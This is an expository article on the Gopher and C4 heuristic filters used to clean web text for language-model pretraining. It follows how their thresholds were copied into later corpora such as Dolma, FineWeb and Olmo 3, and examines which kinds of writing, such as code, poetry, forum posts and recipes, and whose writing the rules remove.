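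The details can't be checked against DeepMind's cleaning software because the company did not release it. Later dataset builders have had to reconstruct it from about a page of prose and a table. Together AI's *redpajama data v2*, which presents a web corpus with quality scores attached, calls its versions of the Gopher and C4 measurements "best effort implementations".

### Rules for web pages only

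Gopher's training collection, MassiveText, has six parts. Rae and colleagues applied the quality and repetition rules only to one of them, MassiveWeb. They filtered the other five for language and for overlap with test data, and removed duplicates from all of those except GitHub and Wikipedia. So 52% of the text Gopher was trained on was never checked against the quality and repetition rules, and quite a lot of it would have failed.

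| Part | Share of training | Gopher rules applied? | Example of what they would delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb | 48% | Yes | Keyword spam |
| Books | 27% | No | Any book over 100,000 words |
| C4 | 10% | No | Cleaned pages under 50 words |
| News | 10% | No | Very short news items |
| GitHub | 3% | No | Program files with many identical lines |
| Wikipedia | 2% | No | Very short entries |

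The mismatch is clearest for books. The average book in MassiveText has 120,000 tokens, or roughly 85,000 words, assuming the 4.23 bytes per token that Rae and colleagues report for books and about six characters a word. Many books must therefore exceed the ceiling of 100,000 words. The longest has over 1.3 million tokens, or more than 900,000 words by the same estimate. A web text of that size is likely to be a data dump, while a book of that size is a long novel or a reference work.

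Ordinary program code can also break the rules. A file of 60 lines may have 20 identical lines that contain only a closing bracket. Nineteen of them count as repeats, a share of 0.32, so the rules remove the file. Code also may not contain the two English stop words that the rules require. Some pages from programming sites still pass, since 0.33% of MassiveWeb's tokens come from GitHub and 0.28% from Stack Overflow. But DeepMind didn't depend on those pages for code, because the separate GitHub part of its dataset supplied whole program files.

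The same rule can also be useful in one source and harmful in another because the sources contain different amounts of junk. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule deletes half of all junk and 5% of all good documents. Among 1,000 web pages, of which 900 are junk, it deletes 450 junk pages and 5 good ones. Among 1,000 books, of which 10 are junk, it deletes 5 junk books and about 50 good ones. A rule that works on raw web pages may therefore not work on a collection that an editor or publisher has already selected.

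When a corpus contains only web pages, the rules run on the kind of source they were written for, but the builder has no separate books and code to make up for what they remove. If the rules delete a page of song lyrics or a programming lesson, the model may never see anything similar. DeepMind could be strict with the web because fewer than half of Gopher's training tokens came from pages that had to pass the rules.

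*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a 24-trillion-token web corpus, loosens some of Gopher's rules to allow for this. Its filter keeps the 50-word minimum but lets duplicated five-word sequences make up 60% of a page's characters instead of 15%, and ten-word sequences 50% instead of 10%. It applies the rule about words without letters only when they exceed 60% of a page's words, and it skips that test for pages that a classifier recognises as mathematics or code. The song with three choruses would pass these duplicate limits even if the first chorus counted as a repeat, because half of its text would then be duplicated and the strictest limit is 50%.

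## How did the rules pass from one corpus to the next?

Most builders copied Gopher's thresholds, either from the 2021 paper or from someone who had already copied them. Few changed them as much as the *Essential-Web* team did. By contrast, builders usually took only some of the C4 rules.

### From Gopher to the corpora of 2026

RefinedWeb, the 2023 corpus behind the Falcon models, adopted Gopher's page rules but used line rules of its own instead of C4's.

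*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) presents a corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built so that outsiders could study how training data affects models. The team wanted the corpus to resemble the data behind existing models, so it followed established practice where it knew it. It kept the Gopher rules but only one of C4's, the terminal punctuation rule. That rule alone marked 22.73% of the characters for removal, while the whole Gopher set marked 15.23%. The team chose this combination after training small models on the alternatives.

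In FineWeb, also from 2024, Penedo and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice about C4. They kept most of its rules, along with Gopher's thresholds, but left out the terminal punctuation rule because of results from their own experiments.

Li and colleagues, who built the corpus DCLM-Baseline for *DataComp-LM*, chose a whole set of rules at once. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on four existing corpora and adopted the filters of RefinedWeb, which had the best score at 36.9. RedPajama scored 35.3, Dolma 35.0 and C4 34.2.

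However, the four corpora differed in text extraction as well as in their rules. RefinedWeb used text freshly extracted from the HTML, and the other three used Common Crawl's WET text. In the extraction test in the first section, RefinedWeb's extractor beat WET text by 3.8 points under identical rules. That is more than RefinedWeb's lead over C4, although the test used smaller models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extraction could partly explain the result. RefinedWeb's rules may therefore be no better than Dolma's, and later corpora may have adopted them partly because RefinedWeb had a good extractor.

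Gopher's thresholds were still in use in 2026. *FLUX* lists the quality thresholds unchanged and adds other rules, including one requiring stop words to make up at least 20% of a page. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a small German model for phones, combines a C4-style line filter with a Gopher-style page filter. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-trillion-token English corpus from the company Meituan, whose filters loosen or drop several quality rules but keep all the repetition limits.

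| Corpus or model | What it took | What it changed or added |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Gopher's page rules | Its own line rules |
| Dolma (2024) | Gopher's rules and C4's terminal punctuation rule | Median word length in place of the mean |
| FineWeb (2024) | Gopher's rules and thresholds, most C4 rules | New rules of its own |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | RefinedWeb's rules | A quality classifier after the rules |
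| Olmo 3 (2025) | DCLM's rules, slightly modified | Two rules from the MADLAD-400 corpus |
| FLUX (2026) | Gopher's rules and thresholds | Limits on stop-word share and unclosed brackets |
| CuraWeb (2026) | Gopher's repetition limits and maximum of 100,000 words | Looser limits on length, symbols and letters |

Several thresholds stayed the same in almost every corpus. FLUX and CuraWeb both keep the maximum of 100,000 words, the mean word length of 3 to 10 characters and the limit of 0.20 for the most frequent two-word sequence. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which presents a Chinese and English model, uses the same range for mean word length and the same minimum of two stop words. It also requires stop words to make up at least 6% of a page.

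Sometimes a later corpus kept a rule's threshold but changed what the rule counted. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, describes new stop-word lists for each language but still requires two words from the list, "in line with" Rae and colleagues.

### Olmo 3's heuristic stage

*Olmo 3* describes in unusual detail what the inherited rules do to a recent corpus. It comes from the same institute as Dolma, but its web filtering closely follows DCLM-Baseline, which descends from RefinedWeb. Its listed steps don't include the terminal punctuation rule, which marked more of Dolma's text than all the Gopher rules combined.

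The team began with 252.6 billion pages from 104 crawls between 2013 and 2024.

| Step | Pages removed (billions) | Share of all pages | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filters | 2.3 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Length | 103.4 | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Symbols and letters | 56.5 | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Line edits | 7.1 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| English test | 6.2 | 2.4% | 14.3% |
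| MADLAD rules | 9.3 | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Quality classifiers | 0 | 0% | 24.6% |

The classifiers only score pages at this stage. After all the steps, 38.7 billion pages remain, about 15% of the pool.

*Olmo 3* reports that the heuristic steps remove 76% of the pool. This matches the sum of the first four rows, so it includes the address filters but not the line edits or the MADLAD rules. The whole stage removes about 85%. Both figures count pages, and the share of tokens removed is probably lower because many pages that fail a length test contain hardly any text.

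The individual rows also depend on the order of the tests. A ten-word page full of hash signs would fail both the length test and the symbol test, but it would count only in the length row because the length test runs first. If the team had checked symbols first, the symbol row would be larger and the length row smaller.

The stage took about 1,030 hours on large rented machines and cost roughly $11,300. Split in proportion to computing time, the bill comes to about $900 for the length filters and $3,500 for the repetition filters. That is about $9 per billion pages removed by the length filters and about $110 per billion removed by the repetition filters. The repetition filters take longer because they have to compare every short run of words on a page, while the length filters just count words.

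According to *Olmo 3*, the filters give the same result in any order, so the team moved the English test towards the end to save time. This is true of tests that only keep or delete a page, but the line edits change the text by cutting lines with too many digits or with phrases such as "items in cart". A page may therefore pass the length test before these edits and fail it after them, as with the shorter version of the plumber's page.

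The MADLAD rules, which come from the multilingual web corpus MADLAD-400, mark individual sentences as questionable. Olmo 3's pipeline deletes a page if at least 20% of its sentences are questionable, or if it has fewer than five sentences. The Olmo 3 team tested the rules by ablation and kept only the two that improved the data. One marks sentences with many capitalised words, and the other marks sentences that match a "cursed regex", one of a list of search patterns for unwanted text.

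*Olmo 3* mentions no such test for the older rules in this stage. The MADLAD rules remove less than 4% of the pool, while the length, symbol and repetition rules remove 75%. The team took those rules from DCLM, whose builders had adopted them from RefinedWeb as a set. Some of them might also prove useless if tested one at a time.

The team wrote different rules for other sources. It removed academic PDFs if more than 30% of the document was tables or more than 20% was numbers. It kept Wikipedia entries with as few as 26 words, about half of Gopher's minimum for web pages.

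### Mistakes in copying

Rae and colleagues' word-length rule uses the mean, but Dolma's version uses the median. Lucy and colleagues noticed this when they reused Dolma's rules for *AboutMe*, and they changed the median back to the mean.

For most English prose the two measures give the same verdict, but they can disagree on technical writing. Consider this invented sentence:

```
If x is in A, it is an eigenvalue of a symmetric transformation.
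```

It has 13 words and 50 letters, so the mean is 3.8, but the median is only 2. A page written like this throughout would pass Gopher's rule and fail Dolma's. The opposite can happen on a page with many links, such as one with 60 ordinary words averaging five letters and ten web addresses of 70 characters each. The mean is 14.3, so Gopher's rule removes the page. The links barely change the median, so Dolma's rule keeps it.

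Other papers have since credited the median rule to Gopher. *Mangosteen* (2025), which presents a Thai corpus, attributes it to "the original Gopher Rules". *CuraWeb*'s table of Gopher's original thresholds lists both a mean word length of 3 to 10 and a median of 3.

The same table also lists the stop-word rule twice, once under that name and once as "required_word_count". It marks one copy as removed and the other as retained. *DeGenTWeb* uses the phrase "required words" when it lists Dolma's rules, so the Meituan team probably merged the list in the Gopher paper with one derived from Dolma.

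Meituan's "Gopher Original" column also lists a limit of 10,000 on "transformed_text_len", a rule that Rae and colleagues don't have. Their only maximum length is 100,000 words, which the Meituan table includes too. The table doesn't give a unit for the 10,000. If the unit is characters, the rule would remove any page longer than about 1,700 words, including many ordinary essays.

This mistake could affect a result in *CuraWeb*, which reports that the traditional rules would keep 32.6% of its pages, compared with 87.3% under its revised rules. If the team's traditional set included the median rule and the limit of 10,000, part of the loss under the traditional rules comes from rules that DeepMind didn't write.

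Dolma's repetition rules also differ from Gopher's, though one of the differences is harmless. Gopher has 13 limits, while Lucy and colleagues list 11 for Dolma's version, which omits the two on repeated paragraphs. Those two would have had no effect, because Soldaini and colleagues define a paragraph as any text that ends in a line break, which is the same as a line.

A second difference does affect which pages pass. *DeGenTWeb* lists a limit of 0.30 for the fraction of characters in repeated lines, while Lucy and colleagues give 0.20, as in the Gopher paper. A page with a quarter of its characters in repeated lines passes under the first limit and fails under the second. *DeGenTWeb* and Lucy and colleagues both describe rules taken from Dolma, so at least one of them has changed or miscopied the number.

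A rule can keep its name from one corpus to the next but have a different threshold. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024), which adapts FineWeb's approach to Traditional Chinese, keeps Gopher's limits for page length and symbols, but its stop-word rule, as described, removes only pages with no stop words.

### Default settings

Builders don't have to program these rules themselves. The Allen Institute publishes the Dolma toolkit, Hugging Face publishes a library called datatrove, and Nvidia publishes NeMo Curator. All three include ready-made heuristic filters, many with thresholds already filled in. These are default settings, the values that a program uses unless the user supplies others. In the programming language Python, the first line of such a filter might look like this:

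```
def keep_page(text, min_words=50, max_words=100000):
```

Someone who then writes `keep_page(text)` applies both limits without typing either number, so a colleague who reads the code may not realise that anybody chose the limits.

Shared software saves a lot of work. In the Dolma toolkit, a user specifies the unit of text to test, how to score it and what to do with text that fails. The toolkit runs the job on many processors at once. Replicating the C4 rules with it took Soldaini and colleagues 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that speed, a machine with 192 processors could filter Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw files in about five days.

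Shared code also settles details that the papers leave open, such as whether the first copy of a repeated passage counts as repeated. Teams that run the same version with the same settings will get the same results, including the same mistakes. A user who checks only the published thresholds could easily miss that a program uses the median.

People also justify the rules by pointing to earlier corpora that used them. *From Data to Device* justifies its line and page filters by saying that FineWeb, Dolma and RedPajama-V2 used similar ones. FineWeb and Dolma did remove text with such rules. RedPajama-V2 is a poor precedent because it leaves most of the filtering to its users, a point Soldaini and colleagues make.

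Some corpus builders change the thresholds they inherit. *The German Commons* (2025), which presents a corpus of openly licensed German text, keeps Gopher's limit of 0.10 for hash signs but requires six stop words instead of two. It also lowers the limit on the share of lines that start with a bullet from 0.90 to 0.70.

### What do closed laboratories use?

Google and DeepMind published the rules they used for T5 and Gopher, but companies have since become more secretive. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. They also found too little published detail to reproduce the training data for Llama 2 and Mistral, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

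Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these models' training data went through a 50-word minimum or a stop-word rule. Large companies probably use some fast tests of this kind, since they too have to process billions of pages, but outsiders don't know what thresholds they use or whether they kept Gopher's rules at all.

Recent company papers suggest that at least some commercial teams know the old rules well and no longer trust them with technical text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes subject-specific curation methods that Reflection used to preserve text about science, mathematics and code. For *CuraWeb*, researchers at Meituan, which also trains its own language models, started from Gopher's list and then exempted pages on those same subjects from the rules. However, *CuraWeb* describes a corpus and the small models trained to test it, so Meituan may filter the data for its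 main models differently.

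## Which kinds of text do the rules remove?

The rules suit edited prose, which has full sentences, full stops and paragraphs of some length. People lay out poems, recipes and program code differently, so the rules remove good examples of these along with the junk. It is less clear how often this happens, because most dataset builders count the tokens or pages that a rule removes without sorting them by kind of text. For several kinds, the only evidence of removal is the wording of the rules.

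| Kind of text | Rules most likely to catch it | Evidence of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pages about programming | Curly bracket, "javascript", share of words with letters | Token counts for two of the rules, not split by kind of page |
| Mathematics | Curly bracket, share of words with letters | Report from one corpus team, no separate count |
| Poetry | Terminal punctuation, five-word lines, short lines | Line endings counted in published poems |
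| Lists, recipes, glossaries, tables | Terminal punctuation, bullets, short lines | Wording only |
| Forum posts, chat, transcripts | Terminal punctuation, five-word lines, repeated lines | Wording only |
| Very short texts | 50 words a page, three sentences a page | Page counts, not split by kind of page |

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 page formats. They used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest. Comment sections and discussion forums make up 8.3% of the tokens, transcripts 2.5%, tables and other structured data 2.1%, creative writing 1.9%, question-and-answer forums 0.8% and technical documentation 0.6%.

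These figures describe the text that remained after the team applied RefinedWeb's rules and removed duplicates, which together cut the pool from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Creative writing may make up only 1.9% because the rules removed most of it, or because the web never had much. Running the same classifier on the unfiltered pool would show which.

### Program code and pages about programming

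Here is an invented lesson for beginners:

```
How to colour the text on your web page
A style sheet tells the browser how each part of a page should look.
Open a new file in a text editor and save it in the same folder as your page.
To turn every paragraph blue, type p { color: navy; } on the first line.
Reload the page in your browser, and the text changes colour.
```

C4's code deletes the heading and keeps the next two lines. The fourth line has enough words and ends in a full stop, so the code checks it for curly brackets, finds one, and discards the whole page.

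If the teacher had put the snippet on its own line, the code would have deleted only that line and kept the rest of the page. The page would still have the instructions to open a file, save it and watch the text change colour, but not the snippet to type.

The bracket rule is less likely to remove lessons on JavaScript than lessons on other languages, because the version of the code that Hugging Face hosts runs the "javascript" test first. That test removes a line such as "In JavaScript, a block of code starts with {." before the bracket test can see it, and the rest of the page stays. If the same sentence were about Java, the bracket test would remove the whole page.

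FineWeb probably removes more programming lessons than C4 does, because Penedo and colleagues kept the bracket rule but dropped the terminal punctuation rule, which would have deleted a line like `p { color: navy; }` before the bracket test. The minimum line length doesn't remove that line either, since it has five words if a program splits it at the spaces. The bracket rule would therefore remove both versions of the lesson.

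After applying the Gopher rules and deduplication to the April 2019 crawl, Penedo and colleagues found that the bracket rule removed 2.8% of the remaining tokens. If that crawl is typical, the rule would remove about 560 billion tokens, more than three times the size of C4, from the 20 trillion that FineWeb had at that stage. Some of the removed text must be stray scripts and unfilled templates, but the figure doesn't show how much was teaching material. The "javascript" rule removed less than 0.5% of the tokens.

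Gopher has no bracket rule, but it requires at least 80% of the words on a page to contain a letter. Code with spaces around its operators can fail this rule, because each operator counts as a word. For example, `i = i + 1` is five words, and only two of them contain a letter. Without the spaces, `i=i+1` is a single word that contains a letter, so it counts toward the 80%.

### Mathematics

The letter rule affects arithmetic the same way. The sum `4 + 9 = 13` has five items and no letters, so a page needs 20 ordinary words to offset it. A page of worked sums for schoolchildren, with a short explanation under each, can easily fail. The rule affects algebra less, because `a + b = c` needs only five extra words.

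C4's bracket rule is a bigger danger for advanced mathematics. Many mathematicians type formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses curly brackets constantly and writes one half as `\frac{1}{2}`. They also punctuate formulas as part of the sentence, so a line such as "The area of the triangle is `\frac{1}{2}bh`." passes the terminal punctuation rule, and its brackets then make C4 delete the whole page. This affects pages whose extracted text still contains the LaTeX source. If a website shows its formulas as pictures, the surrounding words may survive with gaps where the formulas were.

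In *CuraWeb*, Li and colleagues at Meituan report that the letter rule discards valuable scientific pages with formulas and LaTeX. They evaluated the rules on sampled pages using model labels and human checks, which is better evidence than inferring the effect from the rule's wording. But their overall figure for the traditional rules combines all subjects, so it doesn't show how much mathematical text was removed.

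It is also unclear which rule *CuraWeb* tested. Under Gopher's wording, `\frac{1}{2}` counts as a word with a letter because it contains "frac", so LaTeX should rarely cause a document to be removed. But *CuraWeb*'s table lists the rule as "alphabetic_char_ratio", which suggests a share of characters. If so, and if spaces count, ordinary prose scores only about 0.83 (five letters out of every six characters), and punctuation lowers that further. A limit of 0.80 would then remove far more than Gopher's rule, including text without mathematics.

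### Poetry

A line of verse can end anywhere in a sentence. Take this stanza, written for the purpose:

```
The heron waits where the river bends,
grey as the post beside him —
and lets the whole afternoon go by,
as though there were more upstream —
```

C4's terminal punctuation rule deletes all four lines. If the stanza ended with a full stop, the rule would keep only the last line, "as though there were more upstream." The Gopher rules don't require lines to end in punctuation. They would remove the stanza if it stood alone, because it has only 26 words, but would keep it as part of a longer poem.

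Bhyravajjula, Walsh and colleagues (2025) studied how poets use blank space in *so much depends / upon / a whitespace*. They counted the punctuation at the ends of lines in about 19,000 English poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. They didn't run any filter, but their counts show what the rule would do to these poems.

| Form | Lines ending in a comma | Lines ending in a full stop |
|---|---|---|
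| Free verse | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Tercets (three-line stanzas) | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Quatrains (four-line stanzas) | 18.5% | 9.0% |
| Couplets | 26.0% | 10.9% |
| Blank verse | 25.6% | 8.4% |
| Common measure (the form of many hymns) | 29.2% | 6.6% |

In free verse, question marks end another 0.9% of lines. Bhyravajjula and colleagues list only the four most common marks for each form, so exclamation marks and closing quotation marks, which aren't listed, can each end at most 0.9% of lines. C4's rule would therefore delete 87% to 89% of free-verse lines. The heavier punctuation in older forms saves few additional lines, because most of it is commas and semicolons.

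The average poem in the collection has 38 lines. At the free-verse rate, about four of them would pass the terminal punctuation rule, and the five-word minimum would then remove the short ones. If three or more remain, the page stays in the corpus, reduced to sentence endings from different parts of the poem. These fragments are probably worse training data than either the full poem or nothing.

FineWeb replaced the terminal punctuation rule with a milder page-level rule, which removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in terminal punctuation. The rate in published free verse is almost exactly the same, so the rule removes poems with few full stops, while poems written in complete sentences may pass. Another FineWeb rule removes pages where at least 67% of the lines have fewer than 30 characters, which includes poems in very short lines, whatever their punctuation.

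This assumes that the poem still has its line breaks when the rules run. Bhyravajjula and colleagues tested several extraction programs on 76 poems by comparing the output with a picture of the web page. Resiliparse, a program that several corpus builders use, preserved the line breaks in 63% of cases. Trafilatura, which Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb, preserved them in 34% and removed all the indentation. If a program joins the lines of a stanza into one block that ends in a full stop, the terminal punctuation rule keeps the whole stanza, but the model receives it as prose.

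### Lists, recipes, glossaries and tables

C4 removes a recipe's ingredient list because lines such as "200 g flour" and "2 eggs" have no terminal punctuation. It keeps instructions written as full sentences, but its five-word minimum deletes short ones such as "Beat in the eggs." and "Bake for 40 minutes." The cleaned recipe may therefore lack the baking time but still describe how to line the tin.

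FineWeb's short-line rule can remove the whole recipe. If the recipe has 12 ingredients on short lines and five longer steps, 12 of its 17 lines are under 30 characters, a share of 0.71. Adding a long introduction of three or four paragraphs brings the share below the limit. Penedo and colleagues report that this rule removed 3.73% of the tokens in their test crawl, but again do not break this figure down by kind of page.

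Many glossary writers leave out the final full stop, so C4 deletes every entry, even a complete definition such as "Selvedge: the finished edge of a woven fabric". Gopher's bullet rule is less strict and removes a page only if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet. It removes a page with 30 bulleted entries and two other lines, because bullets make up 94% of the lines. With two more lines of introduction, the share would fall to 88% and the rule would keep the page.

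C4's terminal punctuation rule removes table rows, and tables of figures can also fail Gopher's letter rule, as the football league table did earlier. These losses probably matter more for facts than for prose, because people put prices, dates, dosages and measurements in tables so that readers can find them quickly.

### Forum posts, chat and transcripts

Many people leave out full stops when they write to each other online. Here is a reply to someone whose sewing machine keeps breaking its thread:

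```
mine did this too when the thread kept snapping on jeans
take the needle out and put it back with the flat side facing away from you
then wind the bobbin again but slower this time
if it still snaps then try a thicker needle because denim wears them out fast
```

The reply has 51 words, all with letters, and includes "the", "and" and "with". It passes every Gopher rule even on a page of its own. C4 deletes all four lines of the reply, but if the person who asked then writes "Thanks so much for the great advice everyone!", C4's line rules keep that sentence because it has eight words and ends with an exclamation mark.

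In transcripts, short turns cause more trouble than missing punctuation. If a court reporter writes "Did you lock the door that night?" and then "No.", the filter keeps the seven-word question and removes the one-word answer. It also removes interview answers such as "Yes, twice." and "I don't remember.", so a filtered transcript can contain a series of questions with most of the short answers missing.

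Gopher's repetition rules can remove a whole transcript if the speakers' names are on separate lines. In a 100-line transcript with two speakers, where half the lines are names, 48 lines are repeated names, so the share of repeated lines is 0.48, above the limit of 0.30. A transcript with the name and the speech on the same line avoids this problem.

Chat logs also have time stamps. In "14:32 Anna: running late", three of the four words (75%) contain a letter, so a log full of such messages fails the letter rule.

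Figures from Wettig and colleagues suggest that the Gopher rules keep a lot of conversation. Comment sections and forums are the fourth-largest of the 24 formats in their corpus, after personal blogs, product pages and news articles. The corpus was filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, which include Gopher's page rules but not C4's terminal punctuation rule. The forum reply above would have been kept under those rules, so corpora that apply the C4 rule are the most likely to lack informal speech.

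### Very short texts

Haiku, proverbs, limericks and jokes rarely reach 50 words. When a page contains only one of them, Gopher's length rule removes it, and C4's three-sentence minimum usually does too. An anthology page with 50 haiku passes Gopher's minimum because the rule applies to the whole page. C4 would still delete most of the haiku, because their lines tend to have fewer than five words.

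Length filters removed more of *Olmo 3*'s pages than any other step. Even the good pages they removed would add few tokens, but losing them matters more if a builder wants the model to know how people write short texts.

### Is the missing text junk, or available elsewhere?

One good reason to accept these losses is that most unpunctuated lines on the web are menus, buttons and advertising, so a rule that removes them does far more good than harm. Tests of the C4 rules by Penedo and colleagues give this some support. The terminal punctuation rule removed about 30% of the tokens, far more than any other rule, and produced the biggest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a short description.

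However, that 30% came from text that trafilatura had already stripped of most menus and that the Gopher rules had checked. Menu items are a word or two long, so it would take a great many to make up 30% of the tokens. Much of the removed text was probably something else, such as headings, product details, lists and comments. The gain on HellaSwag shows that a model can do better on that benchmark without this text, but not that the text was junk.

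The rules also don't remove clutter especially well. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, lists of links and teasers still make up 7.9% of the tokens, and spam and advertising another 2.2%. Their combined 10.1% exceeds the 7.9% for transcripts, structured data, creative writing, question-and-answer forums and documentation together. RefinedWeb's rules evidently let through many pages with acceptable form but poor content.

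The second reason is that builders can add code, mathematics and books from separate sources, as DeepMind did for Gopher. Wettig and colleagues mention a web address filter in RefinedWeb that was originally designed to exclude good sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so that builders could add them by hand. Wettig and colleagues chose not to use it. A builder who copies such a filter but forgets to add those sites back loses their text.

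Separate sources make good some of the losses much better than others.

| Kind of text | Usual source | What it restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Code repositories | Complete program files | Snippets beside a beginner's explanation |
| Talk about code | Stack Overflow | Questions with answers | Blog comments, chat, small forums |
| Mathematics | Academic papers | Research mathematics | School exercises, informal explanations |
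| Poetry | Books | Published poems | Amateur verse, much of the layout |
| Forum speech | Reddit, in some corpora | One large site | Most other forums |
| Recipes and glossaries | Cookbooks and reference works, if included | Edited versions | Home cooks' and hobbyists' own pages |

**Code** best supports the defence, because repositories supply far more of it, and in better condition, than web pages could. But repositories contain finished programs, and filtering can remove the examples from a tutorial and leave only the explanation. Text that connects the two, by explaining what a line of code does or why a beginner's version fails, remains intact only if the filters keep the whole page. Stack Overflow fills part of this gap, though Wettig and colleagues describe such additions as small compared with the web data.

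Some published **poetry** gets into Dolma, whose builders used the terminal punctuation rule. Bhyravajjula and colleagues searched Dolma for a random sample of 3,692 of the published poems and found exact matches for lines from 42.5% of them. A Google Books domain had the most matches, so some of the verse comes from digitised books. These matches don't show that Dolma contains the whole poems, because critics quote single lines. Bhyravajjula and colleagues also suspect that text recognition errors damage the spacing in scanned books.

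Books can't replace amateur verse in the training data, because it hasn't been published in them. The same study collected about 12,000 poems from a Reddit forum where people share their own work. These differ somewhat from the published poems. They are shorter, averaging 27 lines instead of 38, and those in free verse use less indentation, possibly because formatting is hard on Reddit.

Of the kinds of text the rules remove, **forum discussion** is the least well replaced by other sources. Early corpora often included Reddit as a separate source, but in a corpus made only from filtered web pages, such as FineWeb, the only forum threads are those that pass the rules. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that adding other material, such as books and speech transcripts, could improve FineWeb, and they leave that to its users.

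### Does a model get worse at the forms it has not read?

The rules probably make a model worse at predicting the kinds of text they remove, since pretraining teaches a model to predict the kinds of text in its corpus. The available measurements support this, but they come from quality classifiers, which remove text for different reasons than the rules do.

Penedo and colleagues compared two models of the same size, one trained on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus that a classifier selected for educational value. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Each model did better on the kind of writing its corpus favoured. The FineWeb model had lower perplexity on Reddit and other broad web sources, and the FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code.

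Wettig and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained a model on only the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier ranked highest. Its average benchmark score was 54.2, compared with 51.6 for a model trained on a random sample of their corpus, but it was worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Its perplexity on pages held back from the corpus was 14.7, compared with 12.1 for the model trained on the random sample.

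Scores on benchmarks of this kind would hardly drop if the training data lost a literary or spoken form. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of the 24 formats, then predicted which mixture would do best on HellaSwag and MMLU, a set of exam questions. The predicted mixture cuts creative writing from 1.9% to 0.3% of the tokens and transcripts from 2.5% to 0.1%, and raises question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.8%. A builder guided by these two benchmarks would conclude that poems and interviews are nearly worthless, because neither benchmark measures how well a model writes a poem or follows an interview.

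Studies of poetry have tested models' ability with poems directly, but with less control over the training data. Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, tested whether models recognise a poem's form more reliably when the poem occurs in pretraining data. They found signs of this effect but call the results inconclusive. In Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote sonnets and villanelles of the right length, but their poems were much more uniform than human ones and used rhyme and four-line stanzas heavily.

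The evidence doesn't show that the filters caused this sameness. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it filtered the data, and later training could have the same effect. Bhyravajjula and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never indent lines in unusual ways by default, but use more indentation than published poets when a prompt asks for creative spacing, so the models had evidently learned something about layout.

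The poetry studies examined finished models, and the classifier experiments changed subject matter and style along with form, so none of them isolates the effect of removing verse. A more informative experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one of them on data without verse, and test both on poems absent from both training sets. The same design would work for forum posts, where the terminal punctuation rule removes useful answers like the one about the needle.

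## Whose writing do the rules remove?

The Gopher rules remove pages from shops and visual artists about twice as often as pages from lawyers and counsellors. Their removal rates differ little between parts of the world. C4's blocklist is most likely to remove text in African American and Hispanic-aligned English and text that mentions sexual orientation. These results concern different kinds of rule, since a blocklist tests which words a page contains and the Gopher rules test its form.

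### Ten million websites and their makers

Web crawls don't record who wrote the text they collect, so Lucy and colleagues looked for websites that have a page about their maker. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and found 10.3 million sites. They also took one other page at random from each site. They used the about page to identify the maker and applied the filters to the random page.

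They sorted the about pages into 50 topics by the words on them. To separate individuals from organisations, they used addresses such as "about-me" and "about-us" where they could. For the rest, they trained a classifier based mainly on pronouns and personal names. Three-quarters of the sites belong to organisations.

To identify occupations, the team marked the words people used for their own roles in 1,000 sentences, then trained a language model to find such words in other text. The model found at least one on 78% of individuals' about pages. The results cover 780 common roles, including some that aren't jobs, such as "mother".

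Another program matched place names to countries, and each site got the country its about page named most often. This worked for 63% of sites. The team checked a sample of 200 pages by hand, and about 79% of the sites with a country came from or operated in the one named most often. The study leaves out race and gender because people seldom state them on such pages and guesses could be wrong.

### What each rule catches

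This table gives the share of pages that fail each Gopher rule or group of rules.

| Rule | All sites | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.1% | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Repetition | 13.4% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Stop words | 9.7% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Letters | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Lines ending in an ellipsis | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Mean word length | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Symbols | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
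| Bullets | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

The shares for all sites add up to 49%, but the rules together remove only about 28% of the pages. They overlap because one page can fail several tests, and Lucy and colleagues count it under each. A removed page fails 1.8 of the eight on average. Here is an invented page from a jewellery shop:

```
Silver hoop earrings
£24
Add to basket
Silver hoop earrings, small
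£18
Add to basket
```

The page has 15 words, so it fails the length rule. Its only stop word is "to", so it also fails the stop-word rule if the program requires two different stop words. "Add to basket" takes up 22 of its 70 characters, or 31%, which is over the 18% limit for the most frequent three-word sequence.

A short page can fail a repetition rule without repeating anything. On a page of 20 equally long words, any four in a row make up 20% of the text, and the limit for four-word sequences is 16%. A program that applies the formula without checking that the sequence occurs twice removes the page. Some of the 13.4% in the repetition row may therefore be short pages that repeat nothing.

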